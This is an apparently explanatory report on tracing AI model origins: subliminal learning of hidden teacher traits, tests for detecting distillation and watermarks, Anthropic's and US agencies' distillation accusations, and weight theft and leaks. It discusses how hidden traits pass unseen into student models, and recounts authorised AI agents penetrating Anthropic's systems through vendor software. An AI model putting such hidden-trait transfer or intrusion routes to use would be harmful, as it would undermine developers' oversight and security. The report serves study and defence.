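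*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traced the effect in language models largely to a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to a model's internal values. An instruction to love cats acts much like such a vector, and the student learns a similar one. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, the effect almost disappeared. Different models represent the same idea with different numbers, which would explain why the trait seldom passes between them. But Dubiński and colleagues found that even a vector trained directly for letter counting reached only 48.8%, so steering vectors probably don't explain how every ability passes between models.

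### How strict the condition is

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer when the teacher and student came from different base models, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the two models must share a starting point. Dubiński and colleagues also saw no effect when they trained a Nemotron model on Qwen's answers. It scored 9.5% at letter counting, compared with 9.3% for its control.

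Tang and colleagues have since shown that a shared start isn't necessary, though it makes a large difference. They trained thousands of small students on numbers from animal-loving teachers and counted the students whose preference was stronger than every control student's. The last column of the table covers only these students.

| What the teacher and student had in common | Students above every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
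|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Even the small effects were much too common to be due to chance. But the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the student models worse at ordinary text.

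On-policy distillation passed the preference from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The students could learn from the probabilities the teacher gave to animal names, even though the text contained none. When the researchers kept only the teacher's top tokens and removed animal names from the loss, almost none of the preference passed from the smaller Pythia model to the larger one.

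While preparing these comparisons, Tang and colleagues found that some PolyPythia models labelled as having different starting weights shared the same ones, so the team had to train replacements.

Subliminal learning also depends on the training method and the model. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights rather than a LoRA adapter. Feng and colleagues found a similar gap using 25,800 number sequences. A student chose cats 3% of the time when all its weights were trained, compared with 87% for a student with a rank-1 adapter. But they got transfer in high-rank adapters by penalising large weight changes, and in models with all weights trained by using far more data. LoRA therefore strengthens the effect but isn't its cause. Some models seem resistant, since van der Weijden and colleagues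 found almost no effect in Ministral-8B.

Tests can also miss a trait that a student model has. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a Qwen student chose wolves 50% of the time with the system prompt used in its training, but only 13% of the time with an empty one. The original model chose them 9% of the time. Feng and colleagues found students that answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal but still put the teacher's animal into their stories.

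### What this means for tracing

Hidden traits are most likely to pass from one model (the teacher) to another (the student) when a developer trains the student on text generated by a relative of the student's own base model. An investigator therefore needs to know the base models of both. For example, a Nemotron model built from Qwen weights would be a good candidate for hidden-trait testing if the same Qwen checkpoint had also generated some of its training text. A provenance record that omits synthetic data, as Cisco's definition allows, would not show this second link to Qwen.

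A student model can gain a lot of ability from its teacher but few or none of the teacher's hidden traits if the two were built on unrelated base models. The absence of those traits is therefore weak evidence that no distillation took place.

Strong transfer through unrelated data also suggests that two models share weights. This could help investigators test a model that customers can fine-tune but not download. They could fine-tune the suspect model on numbers generated by a biased copy of its possible parent, then check whether the suspect model picks up the bias. The test would need careful controls, because related models that resist the transfer would produce false negatives, and transfer between unrelated models could produce false positives. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that checks based on shared starting weights can miss a signal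 carried by the output layer, which may be similar in models with different starting weights.

### Dividing the credit

Most new models get their abilities from several sources, and researchers disagree about how much distillation contributes. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a post by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that a teacher's text mostly gives a model a head start and that the large gains come from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter comparison suggests the opposite for smaller models. Both can be right, because a student trained on R1's answers benefits from the reinforcement learning that DeepSeek had already done on R1.

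Gains from distillation and later training also build on each other. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists AIME 2024 scores of 55.5% for the 7-billion-parameter R1 student and 69.8% for Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, which Skywork made by training that student further with reinforcement learning. The 14.3-point gain came after distillation, but Skywork might not have reached 69.8% without starting from a distilled model.

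Suppose a model scores 20% at first, 50% with a teacher alone, 25% with reinforcement learning alone, and 70% with both. Adding the teacher raises the score by 30 points if it comes first and by 45 if it comes after reinforcement learning, and neither figure is more correct. One compromise is the Shapley value, which averages a source's contribution over every possible order. Here it is 37.5 points for the teacher and 12.5 for reinforcement learning. With five sources (three teachers, the developer's own data and reinforcement learning), calculating it means training 2⁵ = 32 combinations, plus any repeats to measure noise.

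Answering a question about one teacher takes a much smaller experiment, called an ablation. The developer goes back to the checkpoint from just before the teacher's text was introduced and repeats the training without it. The other data, the reinforcement learning and the total amount of training should stay the same. The best replacement for the teacher's text is usually a set of answers to the same prompts from the student's own earlier checkpoint, or from another model the developer could lawfully have used. The developer should train each version with several random seeds and evaluate it on tests chosen in advance, including some on subjects that the teacher's text didn't cover.

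*Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows how much a teacher's measured contribution depends on what replaces the teacher in the comparison. Its full method combines reinforcement learning with distillation from a teacher that the student can consult, and the resulting student scored 59.8 when tested without the teacher's help. The score was 47.5 without the distillation step, and 52.1 when the researchers kept the step but replaced the teacher's help with the student's own successful attempts. The teacher therefore contributed 7.7 of the 12.3 points gained from the distillation step, and the rest came from the training method.

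Normally only the student's developer can run such an ablation, since it requires the old checkpoint, the data and the training code. An auditor with the same access could repeat it. Either would have to rerun only the later training stages if the teacher's text was only in the fine-tuning data, but nearly the whole run if it was mixed into pretraining.

The teacher's owner could run a rougher version by training an open-weight model on the answers it logged for a suspected customer and comparing the result with a control student. This would show what a similar model can learn from those answers, but not how much the customer's model learned from them.

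## Proving that a model was trained on another model's answers

Outsiders can't run an ablation on someone else's model. If they suspect distillation, they can examine the student's behaviour, and the teacher's owner can also check its records of who sent which prompts. Weight tests don't help because they detect inherited weights, not copied answers.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

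It is hard to identify a student's teacher by checking which candidate's answers the student assigns the highest probability to, because some teachers write text that almost any model can predict easily. Rawat and colleagues tried this test on their 19 improved students with four candidate teachers. It never identified the right teacher for the students of Qwen3-8B or GPT-OSS-120B.

They did much better by measuring how the student had changed. The investigator needs a reference model, ideally a checkpoint of the student from before the suspected distillation. The score for a candidate teacher T is

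s(T) = L_R(T) − L_S(T),

where L_R(T) and L_S(T) are the average losses per token of the reference model and the student on T's answers. Suppose the reference model has a loss of 1.2 on teacher A's answers and the student has 0.9, while on teacher B's answers they have 0.8 and 0.7. Both models find B's text easier, but the student has improved by 0.3 on A's text and only 0.1 on B's, so A is the likelier teacher.

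This method picked the right teacher for all 19 students, using questions that were not in the students' training data. In one experiment, 32 training examples were enough to reveal the teacher. The method also picked R1 out of ten candidate teachers for seven public models whose developers had openly trained them on R1's answers.

In those tests the real teacher was always on the list. To decide whether the teacher is on the list at all, Rawat and colleagues accept the top candidate only if it beats the runner-up by a clear margin on two sets of questions. This detected 13 of the 19 students. The six it missed were among the seven students of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the only teacher that doesn't write out long reasoning. When the researchers removed the real teacher from the list, the test accepted none of the other candidates, but with only 19 trials the false-positive rate could still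 be as high as about 15%.

The right margin depends heavily on the teacher. When the researchers set it without any examples from that teacher, the test produced false positives in 5 of the 19 trials. This is less of a problem for a teacher's owner, who can train students on the teacher's answers and set the margin from those.

The method has two requirements that are harder to meet. The investigator needs token probabilities from both the student and the reference model, so both usually must have open weights. The investigator also needs the teacher's reasoning traces. When the test used only R1's final answers, it failed to identify R1 as the teacher of any of the seven public models. Many commercial providers hide their models' reasoning or show only summaries, so outsiders can't test properly for some of the most likely teachers.

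### Testing with text alone

Public models often go through several rounds of training by different developers, and the checkpoint from before the distillation may no longer be available. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a test called SCOUT that needs only the text that the student and the candidate teachers generate now.

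SCOUT compares grammar rather than vocabulary. It replaces each word with its part of speech, counts sequences of three to five of these labels, and averages the counts into a profile for each candidate teacher. It then drops the sequences that all candidates use at similar rates and measures the distance between the student's answers and each profile.

Some candidates have an ordinary style that is close to everyone's, so SCOUT compares each distance with those of the other candidates:

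Z = (d − μ) / σ,

where μ is the average distance of the other candidates from the same profile and σ is the spread of those distances. Suppose the student's distance is 0.30 from A and 0.40 from B. If the other candidates average 0.32 from A with a spread of 0.04, A's score is −0.5. If they average 0.55 from B with a spread of 0.05, B's score is −3. SCOUT picks B, because the student is unusually close to B and only ordinarily close to A.

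Jang and colleagues tested 12 public models that other developers had made by further training two of DeepSeek's R1 students. SCOUT correctly traced all 12 to R1, with both mathematics and conversation prompts. With mathematics prompts, the reference-based method also got all 12 right when its reference was the original base model, but only 3 when its reference was the R1 student, which had already learned from R1. With conversation prompts, even using the original base model as its reference, it got none right on one set and 4 on the other.

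These 12 models share one teacher and two base models, so they are much weaker evidence than 12 unrelated cases. In separate experiments with three teachers, SCOUT detected 18 of 19 students trained on mathematics and 15 of 19 trained on conversation. It produced no false positives when the researchers removed the true teacher.

A negative result is less informative than a positive one. Jang and colleagues found that enough further fine-tuning could prevent the methods they tried from identifying an earlier teacher, and they warn that failing to detect a teacher doesn't show that the developer never used it.

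### Teachers that learned from one another

Both methods become much less reliable when the candidate teachers resemble each other. Jang and colleagues report that SCOUT's accuracy fell sharply when they added models closely related to the teacher to the list of candidates. Rawat and colleagues don't know which model their test would identify if one teacher wrote the training text and another rewrote it.

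Their results for three well-known models show how hard such evidence can be to interpret. The clearest case is Alibaba's QwQ-32B. Alibaba released a preview in November 2024, DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Alibaba released the final version in March. With the preview as the reference model, R1 ranked well ahead of every other candidate. This is consistent with Alibaba having trained QwQ-32B on R1's answers between the two releases.

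For R1 itself, the top candidates for its teacher included OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview. Rawat and colleagues also looked for a habit specific to o1 and o3, which use unusual Unicode characters more often than other models. They measured how much a student's loss rises when these characters are spelled out as codes. The rise was 0.06 to 0.07 for students they had trained on o1's answers, at most 0.04 for unrelated models, and 0.94 for R1. R1's rise was 13 times as large as that of known o1 students, so it probably has some other cause, such as the much older DeepSeek model that served as R1's reference.

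The third case is GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight family. With GPT-2 XL as the reference, the highest-ranked teachers were R1 and the QwQ preview. Rawat and colleagues, one of whom works at OpenAI, call this result highly uncertain. Taken literally, it would mean that OpenAI had trained on the output of Chinese models, but Rawat and colleagues suggest that all these models may share an influence from o1. They point out that o1 would rank too low in any such test because OpenAI hides its reasoning.

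A teacher with hidden reasoning can therefore rank below its own students in a list of possible sources, so an accuser may name the wrong company. It is usually safest to read a positive result as showing that the student learned from the named model or a closely related one.

### A model that gives another model's name

Soon after DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, users noticed that it often called itself ChatGPT. This is weak evidence of distillation, because the web contains many ChatGPT transcripts, and a model can learn from them that AI assistants are usually called ChatGPT. An honest developer might never think to check for this. A careful developer who had trained on ChatGPT's answers would remove the evidence, since a short system prompt or a few training examples can set the name a model uses for itself.

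Suppose 30% of models distilled from ChatGPT give its name, compared with 10% of other models. An investigator who thought there was a 20% chance that a model was distilled from ChatGPT should raise that estimate to only about 43% if the model gives the name.

The service may also be passing the question on to someone else's model, so a chatbot that calls itself Claude might actually be Anthropic's Claude. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found that resellers appeared to substitute one model for another, and Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of silently sending some of their customers' requests to Claude.

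### Testing the student on logged answers

The teacher's owner has an advantage over outside investigators because it may have logged the exact answers a suspected customer received. *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (Chen and Du, 2026) uses such logs to test whether one specific suspect model was trained on one specific teacher's answers.

The auditor trains two groups of "shadow" models from the same base model. The distilled group learns the teacher's reasoning for the logged questions, while the independent group learns reference answers that the teacher didn't write. The auditor then measures how well each model predicts the teacher's reasoning. For each question, this shows whether the suspect's score looks more like those of the distilled group or the independent group. Adding up the evidence over all N questions gives

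Λ = Σᵢ log [p(gᵢ | distilled) / p(gᵢ | independent)],

where gᵢ is the suspect's score on question i. If none of M independent shadow models has a Λ as high as the suspect's, the p-value is 1/(M + 1).

A single question was little use, because a distilled model scored higher than an independent one only about 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With 500 questions and 50 shadow models in each group, the two groups' scores did not overlap, and the test detected every distilled suspect at a p-value of about 0.02. Suspects trained on paraphrased reasoning scored closer to the independent group, but the test still detected them at the 5% level.

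Chen and Du acknowledge that the method is expensive for large models. It also assumes that the suspect model was trained on the logged answers, using the same procedure as the shadow models. None of the independent models learned from another teacher's reasoning, although a suspect that learned from a different reasoning model might also predict this teacher's outputs unusually well. The reported p-value doesn't account for this possibility, which would often be the main alternative explanation in a real dispute.

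An owner could deal with this by comparing the answers it sent with answers it never sent. For each logged prompt, it would generate a fresh answer with the same version of the teacher and the same settings. A suspect model that never trained on the logged answers would give them the higher probability about half the time, even if it learned from a very similar model. If it did so for 5,200 of 10,000 prompts, the p-value would be about 0.00003. The owner would have to keep the old model and the full prompts, and publish a hash of the logs before the suspect model appeared so that any later changes to them could be detected.

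Even a very low p-value would leave open how the developer got the answers. A reseller or a customer might have passed them on.

### Watermarks that pass to a student

*Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has watermarked the text of Claude models released since August 2026. Normally, a model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. In the kind of watermark the paper studies, a secret key replaces part of this randomness. The text looks ordinary and each token is as likely as before, but the chosen tokens fit the key better than chance. A student model trained on enough of this text learns a faint preference for tokens that fit the key.

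Their test looks for that preference in the student's answers:

1. Collect answers from the suspect, and have the teacher write answers under the real key and under many decoy keys that it has never used for customers.
2. For each collection of answers, calculate how the weights of a small, unrelated model would have to change to make that text more probable.
3. Remove the directions of change that are common to the text of ordinary models, since these reflect the subject and format.
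4. Check whether what remains of the suspect's direction is closer to the real key's direction than to those of the decoys.

If the real key ranks first against 999 decoys, the p-value is 0.001. This p-value is exact, as in the permutation test for weights, because the owner drew the real key at random. If the suspect model never learned from the watermarked text, the real key is no more likely than any decoy to rank first. A similar writing style or a shared teacher can't cause a false positive, because the teacher writes in the same style under every key.

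Chang, Elsahar and colleagues trained 1,200 student models on watermarked mathematical reasoning. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the test detected 79% of the students when the watermark depended on a window of one token and 45% when it depended on three. The best earlier text-only test detected 29% and 1.3% in the same two cases. Quantization, pruning and reinforcement learning left the signal intact, but further training on unmarked text weakened it.

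The watermark doesn't show who queried the teacher, because people post Claude's answers online and a developer could pick up the watermark by collecting web pages. The teacher's owner would need evidence that public text alone couldn't produce a signal that strong. A watermark introduced in August 2026 also can't help with answers collected before then, including those collected in the campaigns that Anthropic reported in February and June.

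A sampling watermark also disappears if someone steals the weights and runs the model without it. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), te Lintelo, Wu and Picek therefore put the mark in the weights of a mixture-of-experts model. They train a few secretly chosen experts to favour words on a secret list. To test a text, the owner runs it through their own copy of the model, finds where those experts would have been active, and checks whether the next words come from the list unusually often.

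With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked text, the test identified 92.5% of the marked models' text on average. After the researchers distilled a marked model into a student model without experts, the test still identified 79.2% to 81.1% of the student's text. The mark worsened the models' perplexity by 14% but reduced their benchmark accuracy by only 0.4%.

### Anthropic's attributions

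The most prominent accusations of 2026 rest mainly on access records. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges | How Anthropic says it identified the company |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Request metadata that led to specific researchers; accounts with shared payment methods and coordinated timing |
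| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata and infrastructure; timing that matched its public product plans |

Anthropic also says that in some cases other companies saw the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the developers allegedly went through resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' traffic with traffic from unrelated customers.

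Anthropic argues that a single request to act as an expert data analyst is unremarkable, but that tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts indicate an effort to train another model. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

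In June, Anthropic wrote to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the leaders of the US Senate Banking Committee, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. Anthropic alleged that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*).

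In September Anthropic published a longer report on seven Chinese labs. According to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), the report attributes 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba operation, about five times the June figure. The report also alleges that labs used stolen credit cards and API keys, bought users' transcripts from resellers, and fed their own users' conversations into Claude.

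### The US government's advisory

On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made the accusation official in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu) had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Anthropic's logs can't show who queried Gemini or Grok, so the agencies must have had other sources too.

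The agencies list the models that each company allegedly copied from, but the dates for DeepSeek are seriously inconsistent. They say DeepSeek used 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and at least nine of the 12 models came out later, including Claude 3.7 (February 2025), Grok 4 (July), GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 (August), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (late September).

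Later versions explain part of this. DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, then released V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. If "V3" means the whole family, every model on the list could have contributed to some version of it. The agencies seem to use names this loosely elsewhere. They list Gemini 3 Pro as a source for MiniMax's M2, but M2 came out in October 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro in November. M2's successor, M2.1, came out in December.

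Even on this reading, the stated period doesn't match the list of models. GPT-5, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 had not been publicly released by mid-2025, so either the end date is wrong or the list covers a longer period. The agencies also describe R1 as "released in early 2025", which points to the original version.

These errors make the list poor evidence about the original V3 and R1, the models that made DeepSeek famous, though they don't show that DeepSeek is innocent. At most three of the listed models (GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps "GPT-4 Mini", if that means GPT-4o mini) could have contributed to V3 and R1. DeepSeek's researchers had already told reviewers of the R1 paper in 2025 that R1 hadn't learned from reasoning written by OpenAI's models, though its base model had learned from web pages that might include AI-written text.

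### Replies and criticism

China's Commerce Ministry said the US government's accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). Alibaba, which Anthropic accused in June, didn't respond to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times before it went to press, Chen and Zhang reported in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026). They quoted Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a common technique and the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". His remarks challenge Anthropic's motives and the seriousness of the conduct, but don't address whether the accounts were Alibaba's.

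Anthropic has an interest in the outcome. It competes with the companies it accuses, and Fudan University (2026) points out that Anthropic also used its February announcement to argue for US controls on chip exports to China. Anthropic is also the only party with access to its logs.

*中国大模型创始人在政治上很愚蠢* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, argues that Anthropic combined three different matters under the label "distillation attack": breach of contract, fraud through fake accounts, and the secret forwarding of users' requests. The commentary also criticizes the Chinese developers, whose founders it calls politically foolish in its headline. The distinction matters because evidence for one of these isn't evidence for the others. For example, a company that secretly forwards a customer's question to Claude has misled the customer, whether or not it trains on the answer.

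### From an account to an accusation

A complete accusation has four premises: the accounts belonged to the company, the company trained on the answers, the answers contributed materially to its model, and the use was unauthorised. If each premise had a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole accusation would have only a 66% chance of being true. The table shows which premises each kind of evidence can support.

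| Evidence | Accounts belonged to the company | Answers used in training | Material contribution | Unauthorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata, payments and IP addresses | Yes | No | No | Partly, if they reveal false identities |
| Prompt patterns and timing | Partly | Suggestive | No | No |
| Resemblance in the student's text | No | Suggestive | No | No |
| Inherited watermark | No | Strong | No | No |
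| Student's preference for logged answers over unsent ones | No | Strong | No | No |
| Ablation | No | No | Yes | No |
| Contracts and regional restrictions | No | No | No | Yes |

Anthropic's evidence is strongest on who controlled the accounts. Metadata that leads to named researchers would be hard to dispute if Anthropic read it correctly. Outsiders can't check whether it did, because the February post describes the kinds of evidence without publishing any of the records. The reseller networks also make the counts less certain than the attributions, because Anthropic might correctly tie one account to Moonshot and still misjudge how much of the surrounding traffic was Moonshot's.

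An AI company's employees may use Claude to test a competitor's product or to help with ordinary work, without the company running a distillation campaign. The agencies themselves say that MiniMax used Claude Code for internal software development. Tens of thousands of near-identical prompts are much harder to explain this way, so they do support the claim that someone was collecting training data.

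They still don't show that the data went into a released model. A developer might collect answers and discard them after a disappointing experiment. The February post reports no test of the finished models. Anthropic says it caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model in question, so it would have had a good opportunity to publish a hash of the logs and later test the model on them, especially if MiniMax released the weights.

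A test that looks for Claude's style or for memorized answers would miss some uses of Claude. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric, and those grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. This training may not include any text that Claude wrote, so the student model's style might not resemble Claude's, and it would have no logged answers from Claude to reproduce. The test could also miss a developer that has Claude write practice problems and its own model solve them.

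Whether training on another model's answers was authorised depends on the model and how it was accessed. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had accused the labs of violating "corporate law", but Anthropic's post alleges breaches of its terms of service and regional restrictions. Using fake accounts and stolen payment cards would be much more serious than training on answers that a customer had openly paid for. The agencies' list of sources for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had released under a permissive licence, so anyone could run it privately without an account. Current US export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*.

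### How much distillation explains Chinese progress

The US agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' AI development. Anthropic makes the weaker claim that Chinese developers' advances depend "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. Neither claim follows from the number of exchanges, which measures how much the companies collected rather than how much their models improved.

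If an average answer has 2,000 tokens, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude produced about 0.3 billion tokens, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges produced 26 billion, and Alibaba's 151 million produced about 300 billion. The fine-tuning set for Olmo 3 had about 20 billion tokens, so MiniMax and Alibaba could have built most of a large fine-tuning set from Claude's answers. Copied answers would have made up only a small part of such a set for DeepSeek, unless it also used other models or accounts that Anthropic missed. Even 300 billion tokens is only 1.5% of a 20-trillion-token training run like Upstage's.

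A small amount of data can improve a model a great deal, though, as just 1,000 worked solutions did for s1-32B. If good reasoning traces do as much for larger models, a campaign aimed at reasoning and agentic coding could save a developer many months. MiniMax's quick move to Anthropic's new model suggests the company valued that model's answers highly.

However, a model trained on Claude's answers still needs a strong base model, and distillation through an API doesn't supply the chips, engineering or trillions of tokens needed to build one. Anthropic itself says that extraction at this scale requires advanced chips. Some of the gains also come from reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts, as they did when Skywork further trained a model distilled from R1. Chinese developers may also have done some of the borrowing from each other, if Alibaba did train QwQ-32B on R1's answers.

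Distillation probably helped several of these companies catch up faster in reasoning and agentic coding. The evidence is much stronger for Alibaba and MiniMax than for the original R1, and what has been published doesn't establish that distillation was the main source of their progress. Anthropic could narrow the range of estimates of its contribution by training an earlier open-weight MiniMax model on the 13 million logged exchanges and measuring how much it improves.

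## Stolen and leaked weights

Someone who copies a model's weights gets the whole model and never has to contact the owner again. By contrast, a developer that trains on Claude's answers ends up with a different model and needs access to Claude whenever it wants more answers.

### Theft, leaks and other kinds of taking

Weight theft means copying a model's weights without permission to hold them. The thief may be an outside intruder, or an employee who is allowed to use the model at work but not to take a copy. In a leak, someone who holds a copy legitimately, such as a customer or a researcher, passes it on without permission. In a licence breach, someone who is allowed to have the weights uses them in a way the owner has prohibited, for example in a commercial product. Distillation does not involve taking the weights.

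It helps to distinguish theft from leaks when tracing weights, because the owner usually has a list of people who received them after a leak but may not have one after a break-in. Some definitions cover both. For example, Anthropic's (2026) proposed framework for regulating advanced AI counts any "unauthorized exfiltration" of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident.

Unauthorised use of a hosted model is a smaller loss than theft of its weights, because the owner can end the access by closing an account but can't recall a copy of the weights. In April 2026 a group of outsiders reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access meant for a contractor, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026), an essay on security at AI companies.

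A copy of a model's weights is valuable because running a model costs much less than training one. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimates that running such a model costs less than $0.005 per thousand tokens. At that rate, a thief could generate more than 15 trillion tokens for what GPT-4 cost to train. The thief also needs the architecture, but RAND says the structure of the weights might reveal it.

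The thief also escapes the owner's safeguards. Filters that run on the owner's servers don't apply to the stolen copy, and a thief can remove the safety training, as Thiergart (2025) points out in *Security*. The owner can't see prompts sent to the stolen copy, suspend its users or correct flaws discovered later.

### LLaMA and Miqu

Meta announced its first LLaMA language model in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan. The leaked model was easy to identify because many people had official copies. The Verge reported that one researcher had compared the leaked version with an official one and found that they matched.

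That match didn't help identify the leaker. If every researcher received the same files, the leaked copy matched all of theirs. Meta's records could have shown who had downloaded the weights before the leak, but any of those people could have shared them or been hacked. Meta doesn't appear to have named anyone publicly.

Mistral had never published Miqu, so the public had no official copy to compare with the leaked files. The anonymous uploader's page listed the same prompt format as Mistral's models, which made users suspicious, but anyone can copy a format. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, then confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a "quantised (and watermarked)" version of an old model, which Mistral had retrained from Llama 2. He didn't name the customer or the employee, or say whether the watermark had led Mistral to them.

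Zhu and colleagues later confirmed part of this account. Their permutation test, which checks whether two models' hidden units are in matching order, showed that Miqu shares weights with Llama 2-70B. The test couldn't have shown that Miqu came from Mistral, because many developers had fine-tuned Llama 2-70B and it would link Miqu to all of their models. An outsider would have needed Mistral's own file to show that. Mensch's statement is fairly good evidence that Miqu came from Mistral, partly because it also revealed that Mistral had built an early model on Meta's weights.

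Citing press reports on these two models, RAND said that at least one frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly. Both were leaked by people or organisations that had received the weights legitimately, or by someone who worked for them. As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights. This is only weak evidence that no theft has happened, because a thief can keep the weights private and the owner may never notice.

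### Two companies that said no weights were taken

In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed a security incident and said that their weights were safe.

On 30 September, OpenAI found a recording device hidden in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind a conference-room television. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) describes how the company and the FBI connected the device to an engineer. According to the criminal complaint, security footage showed the engineer near the room about six times in September, although the engineer was not authorized to use it. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, which filmed the engineer checking behind the television. The complaint also says that the engineer left a bag containing identification and another recorder elsewhere in the building. Ifeng reported in November that the engineer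 had pleaded not guilty.

OpenAI said that "at this time" it had "no indications" that the engineer had inappropriately accessed or exfiltrated weights, source code or customer data. An audio recorder couldn't have copied the weights, but it could have captured know-how. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a brief conversation can convey some of the techniques behind AI systems. A rival that used an overheard training method would still train its own weights, so no weight test would detect the leak.

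In the Anthropic incident, the security start-up Cathedral was testing Anthropic's systems under the company's vulnerability disclosure programme. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Cathedral's AI agents got in through ordinary third-party software for sales, human resources and IT. They reached salary details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that the agents had accessed a limited set of systems but said they never reached its model weights, source code or customer conversations.

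Both routes were familiar. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* reproduces RAND's list of ways to attack an AI developer, which includes planting portable devices and going through vendors with access to information.

The two companies' statements make different claims. Anthropic's is that the agents never reached the weights. OpenAI's is that it had found no sign that one particular person took them, in an investigation that was still going on. A company that kept no access logs could truthfully say that it had no indications of theft. How much such a statement is worth depends on the chance that the company's records would have revealed a theft. If p is the probability of theft before anyone checks the records, and d is the chance that the records would reveal one, the probability after a clean search is

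p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

Suppose p is 5%. If the records would reveal 90% of thefts, a search that finds nothing lowers the probability of theft to about 0.5%. If they would reveal only 30%, the probability is still about 3.6%.

Neither company has published the records behind its statement, so outsiders can't check whether the logs covered every place that held a copy of the weights, how far back they went, or whether an intruder could have altered them. Anthropic told Chowdhary that its monitoring flagged "some of" Cathedral's activity before Cathedral reported it, which suggests the monitoring missed the rest.

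Still, there is a good reason to believe Anthropic about Cathedral. According to Chowdhary, Cathedral's own draft list of what its agents reached doesn't include weights, and a start-up that wanted to impress people with its agents is unlikely to have left them out. But someone else might have used the same route earlier, and only Anthropic's logs could rule that out.

### RAND's security levels

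In 2024 a RAND report proposed five security levels for model weights, based partly on interviews with 32 experts. Each level describes the strongest attackers a system could probably stop. The report covers 38 distinct kinds of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
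|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state-level hackers in most of their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable state-level hackers in most of their top-priority operations |

In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on SL5, estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, while some were much further behind. In 2026 *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading companies at roughly SL3. Both estimates are personal judgements, because the companies don't publish full audits of their security. According to the essay, Anthropic has adopted some stronger measures. It allows only approved programs to run, which is an SL4 measure. It also limits outgoing data, but it enforces the limit through its network, whereas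 SL4 calls for hardware to enforce it.

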